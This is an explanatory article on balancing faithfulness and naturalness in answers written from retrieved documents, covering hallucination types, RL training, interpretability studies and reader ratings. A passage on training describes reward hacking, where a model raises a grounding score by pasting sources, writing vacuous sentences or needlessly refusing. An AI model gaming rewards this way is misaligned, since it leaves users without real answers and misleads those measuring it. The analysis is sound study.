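# Faithfulness and naturalness in answers written from retrieved sources

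## What grounded answers are and the two ways they fail

Grounded generation means answering a question from documents supplied with it. Search engines that reply in prose, customer-service assistants and research tools for lawyers all work this way. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds relevant text and a language model writes the answer from it. The aim is to give readers a direct answer that they can still check against a document.

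When a person asks a question, a retrieval step searches a collection, such as a company's help pages, and returns a handful of passages. The system joins the question and the passages into one prompt, usually with instructions on how to answer. The model writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A typical instruction in *GroUSE* (2024), a benchmark for models that grade such answers, requires the model to answer solely from the references. If no passage seems relevant, the model must first state that no document precisely answers the question, and it may then add related information with its source.

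Retrieval can fail by fetching the wrong page or an old one. Even with the right passages in the prompt, the answer can fail in two ways. The model may state things the passages do not support, or it may repeat the passages nearly word for word, so that the answer is accurate but the reader still has to work out what it means for them.

### A shop's refund policy

Suppose a shop's returns policy consists of two sentences: "Unopened items can be refunded within 30 days. Opened items are exchanged for store credit only." A customer who has opened a pair of headphones asks for a refund. The system retrieves the policy, and the model could plausibly write any of these four answers.

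| Answer | Text | Does it follow from the policy? | Does it settle the customer's question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted | "Unopened items can be refunded within 30 days. Opened items are exchanged for store credit only." | Yes | Only if the customer applies the rule |
| Invented | "Yes! You have 30 days to return the headphones for a full refund." | No | Yes, wrongly |
| Paraphrased | "Customers can get a refund within 30 days on items they have not opened. For items they have opened, they can only get store credit." | Yes | Only if the customer applies the rule |
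| Direct | "No, sorry. Since you've opened the headphones, we can't refund them, but you can exchange them for store credit." | Yes | Yes |

The pasted answer is extractive, meaning it reuses the source's wording. The other three are abstractive, meaning they reword the source, condense it or draw conclusions from it. Abstractive text can be faithful or unfaithful, and it can also be no more helpful than a quotation. The paraphrased answer changes most of the words but has the same main defect as the pasted one, because both give a rule about items when the customer asked about their headphones.

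The direct answer is the best of the four, and it requires a small inference. Under the policy, opened items get store credit only, and the customer says the headphones are open. The headphones therefore qualify for store credit but not money. No sentence in the policy states this conclusion, but anyone who accepts the policy and believes the customer has to accept it.

A grader should count such an inference as supported in most cases. Under the fact-checking prompt in *RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations, paraphrases and reasonable inferences count as grounded even if no single sentence of the source contains them, but invented details do not. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a judge model decides whether a response is grounded in the user's request and the document together, and it accepts text that needs no grounding, such as the word "sorry". *GRACE* (2026),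 a benchmark of reasoning over a text, has a stricter rule: every piece of information needed to verify the answer must be in the passage. The direct answer would fail a literal reading of that rule, because the policy does not mention this customer's headphones. So a builder who uses an automatic grader needs to know whether the grader is given the question as well as the passages.

### Faithfulness and truth

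Faithfulness is the degree to which the supplied documents support an answer. A hallucination, here, is a claim in the answer that they do not support. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) treats the two words as antonyms and divides hallucinations into two types. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source. The invented refund is intrinsic because the answer promises cash, while the policy gives only store credit for opened items. Extrinsic hallucinations are claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts. The direct answer would have contained one if it had ended with "for store credit within 30 days", because the policy applies the 30 days to refunds on unopened items and gives no deadline for exchanges.

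An extrinsic hallucination can be true. Suppose the model adds that the customer may have a legal right to a refund if the headphones are faulty. In many places that is correct. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that such additions can make a text more informative, but report that most researchers treat them with caution because nobody can verify them from the source. Tolerance for them is very low in summarization and higher in open-ended conversation, where designers also want to keep the user engaged.

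An answer can also be faithful but false. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) call a response $y$ faithful to the supplied knowledge $K$ if some non-empty part $\Gamma$ of $K$ entails it, so that $y$ cannot be false while everything in $\Gamma$ is true. They define factuality the same way, with knowledge of the world in place of $K$, and prove that every faithful response is factual if $K$ is part of the knowledge of the world. That condition may fail in a real system. If the shop changed its policy last month and the old page is still in the index, the direct answer is faithful but will mislead the customer.

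Some evaluators therefore want a broader standard. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, notes that computer scientists use "groundedness" for adherence to the supplied documents, whether or not those documents are accurate or relevant. A lawyer also needs the cited case to govern the question, so the study judges retrieval and writing together and labels an answer "misgrounded" if it rests on an inapplicable source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines hallucination relative to a specified reference, and requires whoever designs the evaluation to say what the reference is and which source takes precedence when two conflict. For grounded generation, the reference is the set of supplied documents. This narrow choice helps evaluators separate the writing model's errors from those of the search step and of whoever maintains the documents.

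### Naturalness

Naturalness is how well an answer addresses the question in fluent, fitting language instead of reading like pasted source text. Yang and colleagues describe a closely related quality, which they call expressiveness. An expressive response should take part in the conversation as well as deliver information, pick out the relevant knowledge and work it in instead of copying it, and vary its phrasing.

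Their opening example is a chat about basketball. The user calls Stephen Curry their favourite player and asks whether the assistant knew that he has a brother. The supplied text covers his brother Seth's scoring record from June 2021 and trade to the Charlotte Hornets in February 2024. One response recites both facts with their dates and does not respond to what the user said. Another does the same and adds that Seth is the older brother, which the text does not support. The second response fails in both ways, and it shows that a response can copy most of a passage and still invent a detail.

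Fluency is only part of naturalness, and perhaps the less important part. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* includes examples of responses that its graders disqualify even though the document fully supports them. One reads, in full, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The sentence is fluent but leaves out what the challenges were.

Quotation isn't always a fault, either. "No. Opened items are exchanged for store credit only" would serve the headphone customer quite well, even though most of it comes straight from the policy. It works because of the "No", the one word the model had to supply itself. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) also accept that verbatim quotation is preferable in some applications. An obvious case is a reader who needs the exact terms of a contract.

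An answer can therefore be both faithful and natural, as the direct answer is, because a conclusion can follow from premises without reusing their words. In practice, the two goals still conflict. A model that repeats the source has few chances to get it wrong, and every rewording or inference adds another. Pushing a model toward safety may therefore produce pasted text, while the invented refund may result from pushing it toward fluent, engaging replies.

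### How training changes the mix

A builder who dislikes a model's answers can train it further. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the terms with a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the action is switching the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The policy is the rule that picks an action given the temperature. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole answer. The policy is the model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible answers given the prompt.

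The reward is a number assigned to a finished answer. In many systems, it comes from a model trained on people's preferences. In grounded generation, it can come from a support checker, a model that estimates the probability that a passage supports a sentence.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train on such a number. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the task was solving mathematics problems. For each question the policy writes a group of $G$ answers, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$. GRPO then computes the answer's advantage:

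$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In the basic version of GRPO, every token of an answer gets the same advantage. PPO, an older method, trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second model would need.

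Suppose a checker that scores word-for-word matches highest gives the pasted shop answer 1.0, the paraphrased one 0.9, the direct one 0.7 and the invented one 0.2. These scores are only an illustration. The mean of the four is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.31.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted | 1.0 | +0.3 | +0.97 |
| Paraphrased | 0.9 | +0.2 | +0.65 |
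| Direct | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Invented | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.62 |

Training on this group pushes the invented refund down hard, as it should, but it also pushes the pasted answer up more than any other and gives the best answer no push. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, a convention that *OR Else* (2026) mentions. Dividing by three instead of four inside the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.36 and shrinks all the advantages a little, but their order stays the same.

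Because of the division, an advantage reflects how an answer compares with its group, not how large the differences are. In a group with rewards of 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98, the last answer is nearly perfect, but its advantage is −1.73, slightly worse than that of the invented refund above. Lambert describes this as a bias toward questions on which the rewards barely vary, and reports a proposal to drop the division for that reason. If all the answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, as *RePO* (2025) points out. So if the model already pastes the shop's policy every time, and the checker gives each copy 1.0, the reward does not discourage the copying.

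Most training of this kind also includes a KL penalty, a cost for moving the model's output probabilities away from those of the model it started as. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this use is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and the average runs over answers $y$ that the model in training writes. If the starting model began its reply with "Unopened" 30% of the time and the trained one does so 90% of the time, that word contributes log 3, or about 1.1, whenever it appears. A coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to its old habits, and a smaller one leaves it freer to chase reward. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 and subtracted the penalty from the training objective directly, which leaves the rewards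 and advantages untouched. The penalty depends only on how far the probabilities have moved, so it costs as much to move toward better answers as to move the same distance toward worse ones.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) avoids both the sampling and the separate reward. Its data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, for instance the direct answer over the pasted one. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, training minimises

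$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each fraction measures how much likelier an answer has become since training began, and the loss falls as the chosen answer pulls ahead of the rejected one. Only the gap counts. Lambert notes that DPO can lower the probability of both answers, the rejected one further, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers that appear in no pair. The method is also only as good as its pairs. If a builder ranked the shop answers by the checker's scores above, "pasted" would beat "direct" and the model would learn to paste.

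That would be a case of reward hacking, which means raising the reward without learning the behaviour it is meant to teach. Lambert calls the wider problem over-optimization and connects it with Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Over-optimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A model that has learned to paste will score just as well on next week's customers, but the score never measured what the builder wanted.

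Pham and colleagues identify copying as the easiest way to hack a reward based on support, since a sentence taken from the passages is almost automatically supported. A model can also write less and leave out whatever is risky, or decline to answer. It can write vacuous sentences, such as "You have opened the headphones," which count as supported from the question alone and tell the reader nothing. *GroUSE* leaves faithfulness unscored when an answer only states that no document responds to the question, so a needless refusal would escape that measure. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a successor to the FACTS benchmark above, similarly warns that short, evasive responses can "hack" a grounding score. It has judges check separately whether a response sufficiently addresses the request, and counts those that don't as inaccurate however well the document supports them.

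## Why rewording invites invention and copying reads badly

Models invented claims and copied source text long before anyone trained them on support scores, though a poorly chosen reward can make either failure worse. Invention starts with how a model chooses each word.

### Two sources for every word

A model that answers from passages draws its words from two sources, the passages in the prompt and what it learned from its training text. Researchers call the latter parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard models combine both sources in a single probability for each possible next token.

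When a model copies a passage, the passage almost determines the next token. After "Opened items are exchanged for store", the shop's policy continues with "credit". The passage constrains a reworded sentence much less. Suppose the model has begun, "Since you've opened the headphones, you can". The policy allows several continuations, and the model has also seen many other returns policies in training, some of them more generous. "Still return them" is a fluent continuation, and once the model has written that, it could easily go on to promise a refund.

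Every reworded phrase is an opening of this kind. If an answer had ten of them, each with an independent 2% chance of going wrong, about 18% of answers would contain an invention. (The numbers are only an illustration, and real errors aren't independent, since one wrong phrase tends to pull others after it.)

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, looked for this pattern in news summaries from two collections. The reference summaries in CNN/DailyMail stay fairly close to the article, while the one-sentence BBC summaries in XSum mostly don't. The researchers discarded summary sentences that exactly matched a source sentence or part of one, and asked people whether the rest were faithful. BERTSUM, the best of their models, scored 95.0% for faithfulness on CNN/DailyMail and 60.5% on XSum. On CNN/DailyMail, 39% of its three-word sequences did not occur in the article, compared with 98% on XSum.

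However, the two collections differ in more than wording, and the pattern does not hold within CNN/DailyMail. An older model with a built-in copying mechanism had the fewest new sequences, 13%, but scored only 70% for faithfulness. BERTSUM reworded three times as much and was far more faithful. Rewording creates room for error, but how often errors occur depends a good deal on the model.

### Joining facts

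A summarizer can also invent a claim without drawing on learned knowledge, by wrongly combining facts from the source. In an example from *FEQA*, an article reports that the world's oldest person has died a few weeks after turning 117, and gives her date of birth as March 5, 1898. A summarizer wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898," using her date of birth as her date of death.

Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues (2019) studied such joins in *Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization*. They had about four people judge each of 500 sentences that five summarizers had formed by merging two source sentences, along with 100 reference sentences. Of the summarizers' sentences, 38.3% introduced incorrect facts, and the risk depended heavily on how the source sentences were merged.

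| How the two sentences were merged | Faithful | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|
| Joining two stretches of similar length | 82.6% | 86.9% |
| Joining a long stretch to a short one | 69.4% | 80.3% |
| Replacing a pronoun or description with another for the same thing | 53.1% | 82.0% |
| Any other method | 25.2% | 68.2% |

Grammar holds up much better than faithfulness, so a reader can't rely on clumsy prose to reveal an unfaithful sentence. The last row probably exaggerates the danger, because the algorithm that highlighted the two source sentences for the judges often highlighted the wrong ones for these freer merges. Lebanoff and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the judges' answers.

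Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave five language models between two and ten documents and asked for bullet points on a subtopic. For most of the models, the error rate changed by no more than about 5% as documents were added. The error rate rose more, by an average of 10.47% for news and 4.20% for conversations, when the instructions asked only for points that several documents shared, even though the summaries became shorter. Finding a shared point requires comparing documents, and the comparison can fail. However, these errors include any bullet that matched no reference point, and when the researchers read more than 700 of the points by hand, most faults were off-topic, redundant or generic material rather than fabrication.

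The results were more worrying for subtopics that the documents never discussed. Although the prompt told the models to reply that they had found nothing, GPT-4o wrote a summary in up to 44% of these cases and GPT-3.5 Turbo in up to 79%. Both models are old now, but the same situation still arises when a retrieval system returns the wrong page.

### Reference answers that were themselves unfaithful

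Some models learned to add unsupported facts from their training examples. In the XSum dataset, the reference summary is the sentence a BBC journalist wrote to introduce the article, and it often contains facts the article doesn't repeat. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had three annotators mark unsupported words in summaries of 500 articles, and counted a word only if all three had marked it. By that strict standard, 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences contained a hallucination. The rates for the four models they tested, which had trained on such sentences, ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%.

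In one case, the reference dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the journalist knew but that appears nowhere in the article. A model trained on thousands of such sentences learns to include details of this sort, whether or not it has the right ones. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true, but found that over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were false. The references can't explain all the models' errors, because the models also misstated what was in the article. Intrinsic hallucinations appeared in 17% to 20% of their summaries, against 7.4% of the references.

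Conversation data had the same defect. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) examined three collections in which people chatted with a relevant text in front of them. Between 62% and 67% of the human replies were at least partly unsupported by the text. Over half of the hallucinations were opinions, feelings or personal experiences, which are normal in a chat. After GPT-2 was trained on one of the collections, Wizard of Wikipedia, 81% of its replies were at least partly unsupported, compared with 62% of the human replies in that collection.

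Current assistants go through far more varied training, so we can infer little about them from those rates. But the cause can easily return, for example when a company fine-tunes a model on its old support chats. Experienced staff answered those chats from memory, so the model learns to add things that the help pages don't contain.

### Looking for the two sources inside a model

If passages and learned knowledge compete for each word, it might be possible to watch them do so. Most language models are transformers, in which each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers, that passes through a stack of layers. Layer $l$ adds two updates to the state $x$:

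$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + v_{\text{attn}}^{(l)} + v_{\text{ffn}}^{(l)}$$

Attention heads make the first update, bringing in information from earlier tokens, including those in the retrieved passages. Some heads, called copying heads, largely reproduce the tokens they attend to. A feed-forward network makes the second update, working on one token at a time. Earlier research links these networks to stored facts.

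Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, built a score for each part. They used Llama-2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people had marked the hallucinations. For each attention head, they took the 10% of passage tokens that received the most attention, averaged the final-layer states of those tokens into a vector $e$, and measured how closely $e$ resembled the final state $x_n$ of the latest token:

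$$\text{context score} = \cos(e, x_n)$$

For each feed-forward network, they compared the word predictions that one can read off the state just before it and just after it:

$$\text{knowledge score} = \text{JSD}\left(q_{\text{before}} \,\|\, q_{\text{after}}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. A high score means the network changed the prediction a lot.

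Truthful answers had higher context scores than hallucinated ones in 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. The heads most strongly linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46. In the later layers, the feed-forward networks changed predictions more when the answer was hallucinated. Sun and colleagues concluded that the heads usually found the right part of the passage, but that the model later lost this information while adding learned knowledge.

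They also added noise to the copying heads' attention and amplified the late feed-forward networks. Both changes disturbed the model's predictions of truthful answers more than the same changes made elsewhere. This is evidence that the components matter for getting an answer right, but weaker evidence that they cause wrong answers.

Later work casts doubt on this account. RAGTruth combines question answering, news summaries and writing text from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated 86% of the time on the structured-data task, against roughly half the time on the other two. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately naive detector that flags every structured-data answer and nothing else. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores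 above a random truthful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The naive detector scored 0.712, and the token-level version of ReDeEP scored 0.733. ReDeEP fell to 0.636 on question answering alone and to 0.395, worse than guessing, on the structured-data task. The comparison across all 1,024 heads also pooled the tasks, so part of the difference it found may be a difference between tasks.

ReDeEP's settings also did not transfer well between datasets. With Llama-3-8B, those tuned on RAGTruth gave an AUC of 0.50 on another dataset. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) retested ReDeEP on new data and suggests that the knowledge score is less informative when a different model wrote the text.

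*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of ReDeEP's result for learned knowledge. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and the researchers examined the models' internal state at each citation number. Correct citations went with larger feed-forward updates, as if the models' stored knowledge supported the passages. When a citation was correct, the attention and feed-forward updates pointed in similar directions in the smaller model, but were less aligned in the larger one, according to its best detector. Both papers' findings can be true, because *FACTUM* studied which source a model cites rather than what it claims, and measured the size of the update, whereas ReDeEP measured changes in the model's predictions. The 8B data contained only 107 wrong citations, and the full method's AUC of 0.737 was not far above the 0.670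 achieved with plain perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model's text is under its own predictions.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a cleaner design, scoring attention heads by whether they promote the answer in the passage or a competing answer from learned knowledge. It also warns that attention weights do not guarantee that information flowed from one token to another. There is good evidence that models draw on both sources, but researchers haven't settled which parts of a model cause it to use the wrong one. The answer seems to change with the model and the task, so a builder is safer checking the finished text.

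### What goes wrong when a model pastes

Models can also rely too heavily on retrieved text. *InterpDetect* (2025), which builds on ReDeEP, notes a "shortcut" bias in which models do this even where their learned knowledge would complement the text.

Dziri and colleagues found that copying from the source can produce replies that don't fit the conversation. One of their models, CTRL, was a GPT-2 with added control tokens that steered it toward objective, supported replies. On Wizard of Wikipedia, it hallucinated in 36% of its replies, less often than the humans did. But annotators called 42% of its replies uncooperative, meaning that the source text supported them but they didn't fit the conversation, compared with 8.5% of the human replies. Most of CTRL's uncooperative replies copied large chunks of the text, or all of it, without adapting it to what the other person had said.

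Such replies read badly mainly because the writer of the passage was answering a different question. Whoever wrote the shop's policy was explaining its rules, but the customer with the open headphones wants to know whether they can get their money back. Answering them requires applying the rules to their case, which quotation alone can't do.

Pasted text also keeps the level of formality and the relation to the reader that suited its source. "Items must be presented with proof of purchase" is fine on a notice by the till but sounds cold as a reply to someone whose headphones have just broken. An answer that copies from a policy, a product manual and a marketing page can change voice twice in four lines.

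Sentences also depend on their neighbours through pronouns and connectives such as "but" and "therefore". If a model copies sentences without their neighbours and adds no words of its own, the reader has to guess how one copied sentence relates to the next.

### Copied sentences that mislead

A sentence copied without the ones around it can mislead as well as read badly. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) collected 1,600 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles from 16 systems that only extract sentences or parts of sentences. Annotators found at least one of five problems in 30.3% of the summaries.

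| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "they" or "that" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word has no clear referent | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A connective or fragment suggests a false link | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A connective or fragment has lost the text it depends on | 10.7% |
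| Other misleading information | The selection gives a wrong impression | 4.9% |

According to one of the articles, most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest, climbers leave thousands of pounds of trash there, and "that's why" an Indian army team will go up to collect it. One system dropped the sentences about trash, so the team seems to be going because most climbers fail. Another system placed the fragment "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the trash", although in the article they died trying to reach the summit.

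The same thing could happen at the shop if a help page reads, "Headphones come with a one-year warranty. Gift cards are available at the till. They cannot be returned." If a model pastes only the first and last sentences, the customer will read that headphones can't be returned. Both sentences match the page word for word, so a checker that looks at them one at a time may well accept both. Four of the five automatic metrics that Zhang and colleagues tested had little or no correlation with the annotators' overall judgments.

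Most of the summaries in that 30% leave the reader confused rather than misinformed. Only the two "incorrect" types of problem involve claims that the article does not support, and together they affect at most 5% of summaries. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found about 30% and 42% of abstractive summaries of the same kind of article unfaithful. Copying was therefore much safer than the rewording of that period, though it still produced some unsupported claims. The system that took the first three sentences of each article had the fewest problems, and those that picked sentences or fragments from all over the article to match a reference summary had the most, so a model that has to quote does better to quote a continuous passage.

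Pham and colleagues note that a copied sentence is only as reliable as the passage it came from. The same is true of a faithful paraphrase, but the copy may look more official.

### Does copying prevent invention?

Answers that copy more contain fewer unsupported claims, but this alone doesn't show that copying is the reason. Perhaps a model can answer easy questions by copying one sentence from a passage, but must answer hard ones in its own words. Difficulty would then explain both the wording and the errors.

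*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compares six models on RAGTruth's questions and finds less hallucination in the models that copied more. All six answered the same questions, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the result. Differences in model quality could explain it, since a better model may both copy more and hallucinate less.

Pham and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they hold both the question and the model fixed. They sampled eight answers to each question from each of four models. Among a model's answers to the same question, those that copied more scored higher on support, and this held for every model and every collection of questions they sampled. Human labels on RAGTruth also show fewer errors in copied sentences than in those that models word themselves, which suggests that the pattern is not only due to automatic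 checkers favouring exact matches.

Differences in difficulty can still affect a comparison between copied and reworded sentences within one answer. A model can copy what a passage states outright but has to use its own words for anything no passage states, so the sentences it writes itself are harder as well as less tied to the source's wording. To rule this out, someone would have to have models express the same claim both in the source's words and in their own, and compare the error rates.

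Both explanations are probably partly right. A model can't misstate a sentence it copies, and for some questions the passages contain no sentence to copy. In the experiments of Pham and colleagues, untrained models copied least and erred most on ELI5, a set of requests for simple explanations, and ExpertQA, a set of specialists' questions. Good answers to these questions have to be written in new words, so pushing a model to copy more would do little to help the people who ask them.

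## How readers judge invented and copied text, and how close to the source to aim

Readers can usually tell when a pasted answer fails to address their question, but not when a claim is invented. An invented claim such as "You have 30 days to return the headphones for a full refund" reads just like a correct answer, and the customer would much rather believe it than the true one. Reader ratings therefore tend to penalise copying and overlook invention, so a builder who relies on them alone may end up with a model whose answers depart too far from its sources.

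### Four search engines in 2023

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) documents a clear case of people approving of text that its citations didn't support, though the systems it tested are long out of date. The study sent 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam, to each of four early search engines that answered in prose. Thirty-four annotators first rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that an answer was fluent and that it was helpful and informative. They then opened the cited pages and checked the answer against them.

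The answers averaged 4.48 for fluency and 4.50 for usefulness, but their citations fully supported only 51.5% of the statements (citation recall). Of the citations, 74.5% supported the statement beside them (citation precision).

| System | Fluency | Usefulness | Citation recall | Citation precision | Overlap with cited text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% | 44.1 |
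| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 30.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% | 28.6 |

YouChat got the best ratings, although its citations fully supported just one statement in nine. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the worst ratings. Across the four systems, the correlation between citation precision and usefulness was −0.96, where −1 would mean that usefulness falls in a perfectly straight line as precision rises.

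Four points are very few for a correlation. The usefulness scores differ by only 0.28 of a point, and without Bing Chat the correlation drops to about −0.78. The systems also differed in other ways. For example, NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them. Precision isn't the best measure of invention, because it ignores statements that have no citation. The correlation between citation recall and usefulness is only about −0.53. Missing support couldn't be detected from high ratings, but we can't conclude from these figures that people preferred answers because the support was missing.

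Liu and colleagues suspect that copying explains the pattern. They used BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences, to compare each cited statement with the sentences that supported it. Systems with more overlap had more precise citations, with a correlation of 0.80. But a copied sentence may have little to do with the query. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but they didn't answer the question.

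This explanation fits Bing Chat, which copied far more than the others, but it fits the rest less well. YouChat's cited statements overlapped with their sources more than perplexity.ai's did, yet annotators found YouChat more useful.

Copying also made some answers clumsy. When a query asked for a number that no page gave outright, such as how many Grammys Beyoncé has without Destiny's Child, the systems often produced what the researchers call "a stilted agglomeration of statements from various sources." Annotators rated answers to such queries only slightly less fluent, at 4.36 on average against 4.48 overall.

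### Five levels of closeness

In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) deliberately varied how closely answers followed their sources. They defined five levels by how each sentence $u$ relates to the set of quotations $Q$ it cites. In the table, $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ means that the two convey the same information, and $Q \Rightarrow u$ means that the sentence follows from the quotations but may convey less.

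| Level | What the writer may do | Relation | How it might answer the headphone customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets | List excerpts from the sources | $u$ is a quotation | The relevant part of the policy page |
| Quoted | Join exact quotations with a few words | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$, with every quotation inside $u$ | The policy says, "Opened items are exchanged for store credit only." |
| Paraphrased | Reword, keeping all the information | $Q \Leftrightarrow u$ | Customers can only get store credit for items they have opened. |
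| Entailed | Also leave things out and draw conclusions | $Q \Rightarrow u$ | No, sorry. You've opened the headphones, so you can only get store credit. |
| Free | Also add claims without a citation | $Q$ supports only the cited claims | No, but you can get store credit, which never expires. |

(The researchers call the free level "abstractive", a narrower sense of the word than the usual one.)

GPT-4 first wrote the quoted answer from the retrieved snippets. The researchers kept the one of ten attempts with the fewest unquoted words, and on average 82% of the words in the answers they kept were quotations. GPT-4 then rewrote that answer in three ways: in new words, more concisely, and with added information. Because every version started from the same quotations, this is a fairer test of wording than a comparison of commercial products.

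Two more systems brought the total to seven. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and a Google tool then looked for citations. The other was the public version of Google's Gemini in August and September 2024.

The 480 queries were of four kinds: ordinary web searches, web searches that began "Explain to a third-grader", questions that required combining facts from several sources, and health questions. Thirty-one annotators rated the answers' fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. A useful answer had to address the query concisely and in a suitable style. The annotators also judged whether the citations supported each sentence, and the researchers timed them.

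Fluency and usefulness were both lowest for snippets and rose as the writing became freer. Weaving quotations into one answer helped a good deal and paraphrasing helped a little more, but a larger gain in usefulness came at the entailed level, where the model could leave things out and state a conclusion. Worledge and colleagues report that usefulness rose by over 200% from snippets to the freest text. That can't be a change in the average rating, because the scale ran from 1 to 3 and the average could rise by at most 200%, so the direction of the result is easier to trust than its size.

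The researchers sampled quoted answers to study their faults, and 69% to 81% still had the top rating for usefulness, depending on the kind of query.

Support for the sentences weakened as the writing became freer.

| Version | Average length in words | Sentences that their citations don't fully support | Sentences with a relevant citation that supports only part of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 10% | 3% |
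| Paraphrased | 60 | 11% | 7% |
| Entailed | 33 | 15% | 10% |
| Free | 38 | 24% | 12% |
| GPT-4, citations found afterwards | 34 | 57% | 12% |
| Gemini | 48 | 83% | 9% |

The third column overstates invention because it includes sentences with no citation, which account for most of the failures in the last two rows. The final column better shows whether rewording introduces new content, and it rises steadily from quoted to free. Even so, some of the sentences it counts may be based on a source that GPT-4 used but did not cite.

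Free writing also took longer to check. Paraphrasing quotations raised the time needed to verify a sentence by over 40%, and sentences that GPT-4 wrote without sources took up to three times as long as quoted ones. Readers have to decide whether a reworded sentence means the same thing as the original, whereas with a quotation they only have to make sure that it keeps its meaning in context. Condensing may offset some of this because it leaves fewer sentences to check. The entailed answers contained 776 sentences in total and the quoted ones 1,381.

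### Why the best level depends on the question

The limits of paraphrasing are clearest on questions that required several facts. Paraphrased answers to these questions were no more useful than quoted ones, while entailed answers were much more useful. One question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer strung together four quotations about the films and their directors, and the paraphrased answer gave the same facts in longer sentences. Only the entailed answer began with "No". Among the quoted answers with less than the top rating, 52.5% gave the premises without the conclusion, as the pasted refund policy did.

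Paraphrasing didn't help with health questions either, but there the reason was length. Length was the most common fault, affecting 80% of the less useful quoted answers, and a faithful paraphrase is no shorter than its source. When someone asked how often to check their blood sugar, the quoted answer contained nine quotations, including one about putting a drop of blood onto a test strip, while the entailed answer was four sentences long.

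However, the shorter answer also lost a condition. The source recommends a certain blood test "at least twice a year, or as often as [the doctor] recommends", but the shorter answer kept only "at least twice a year". Someone rating it for usefulness would have no reason to notice the omission.

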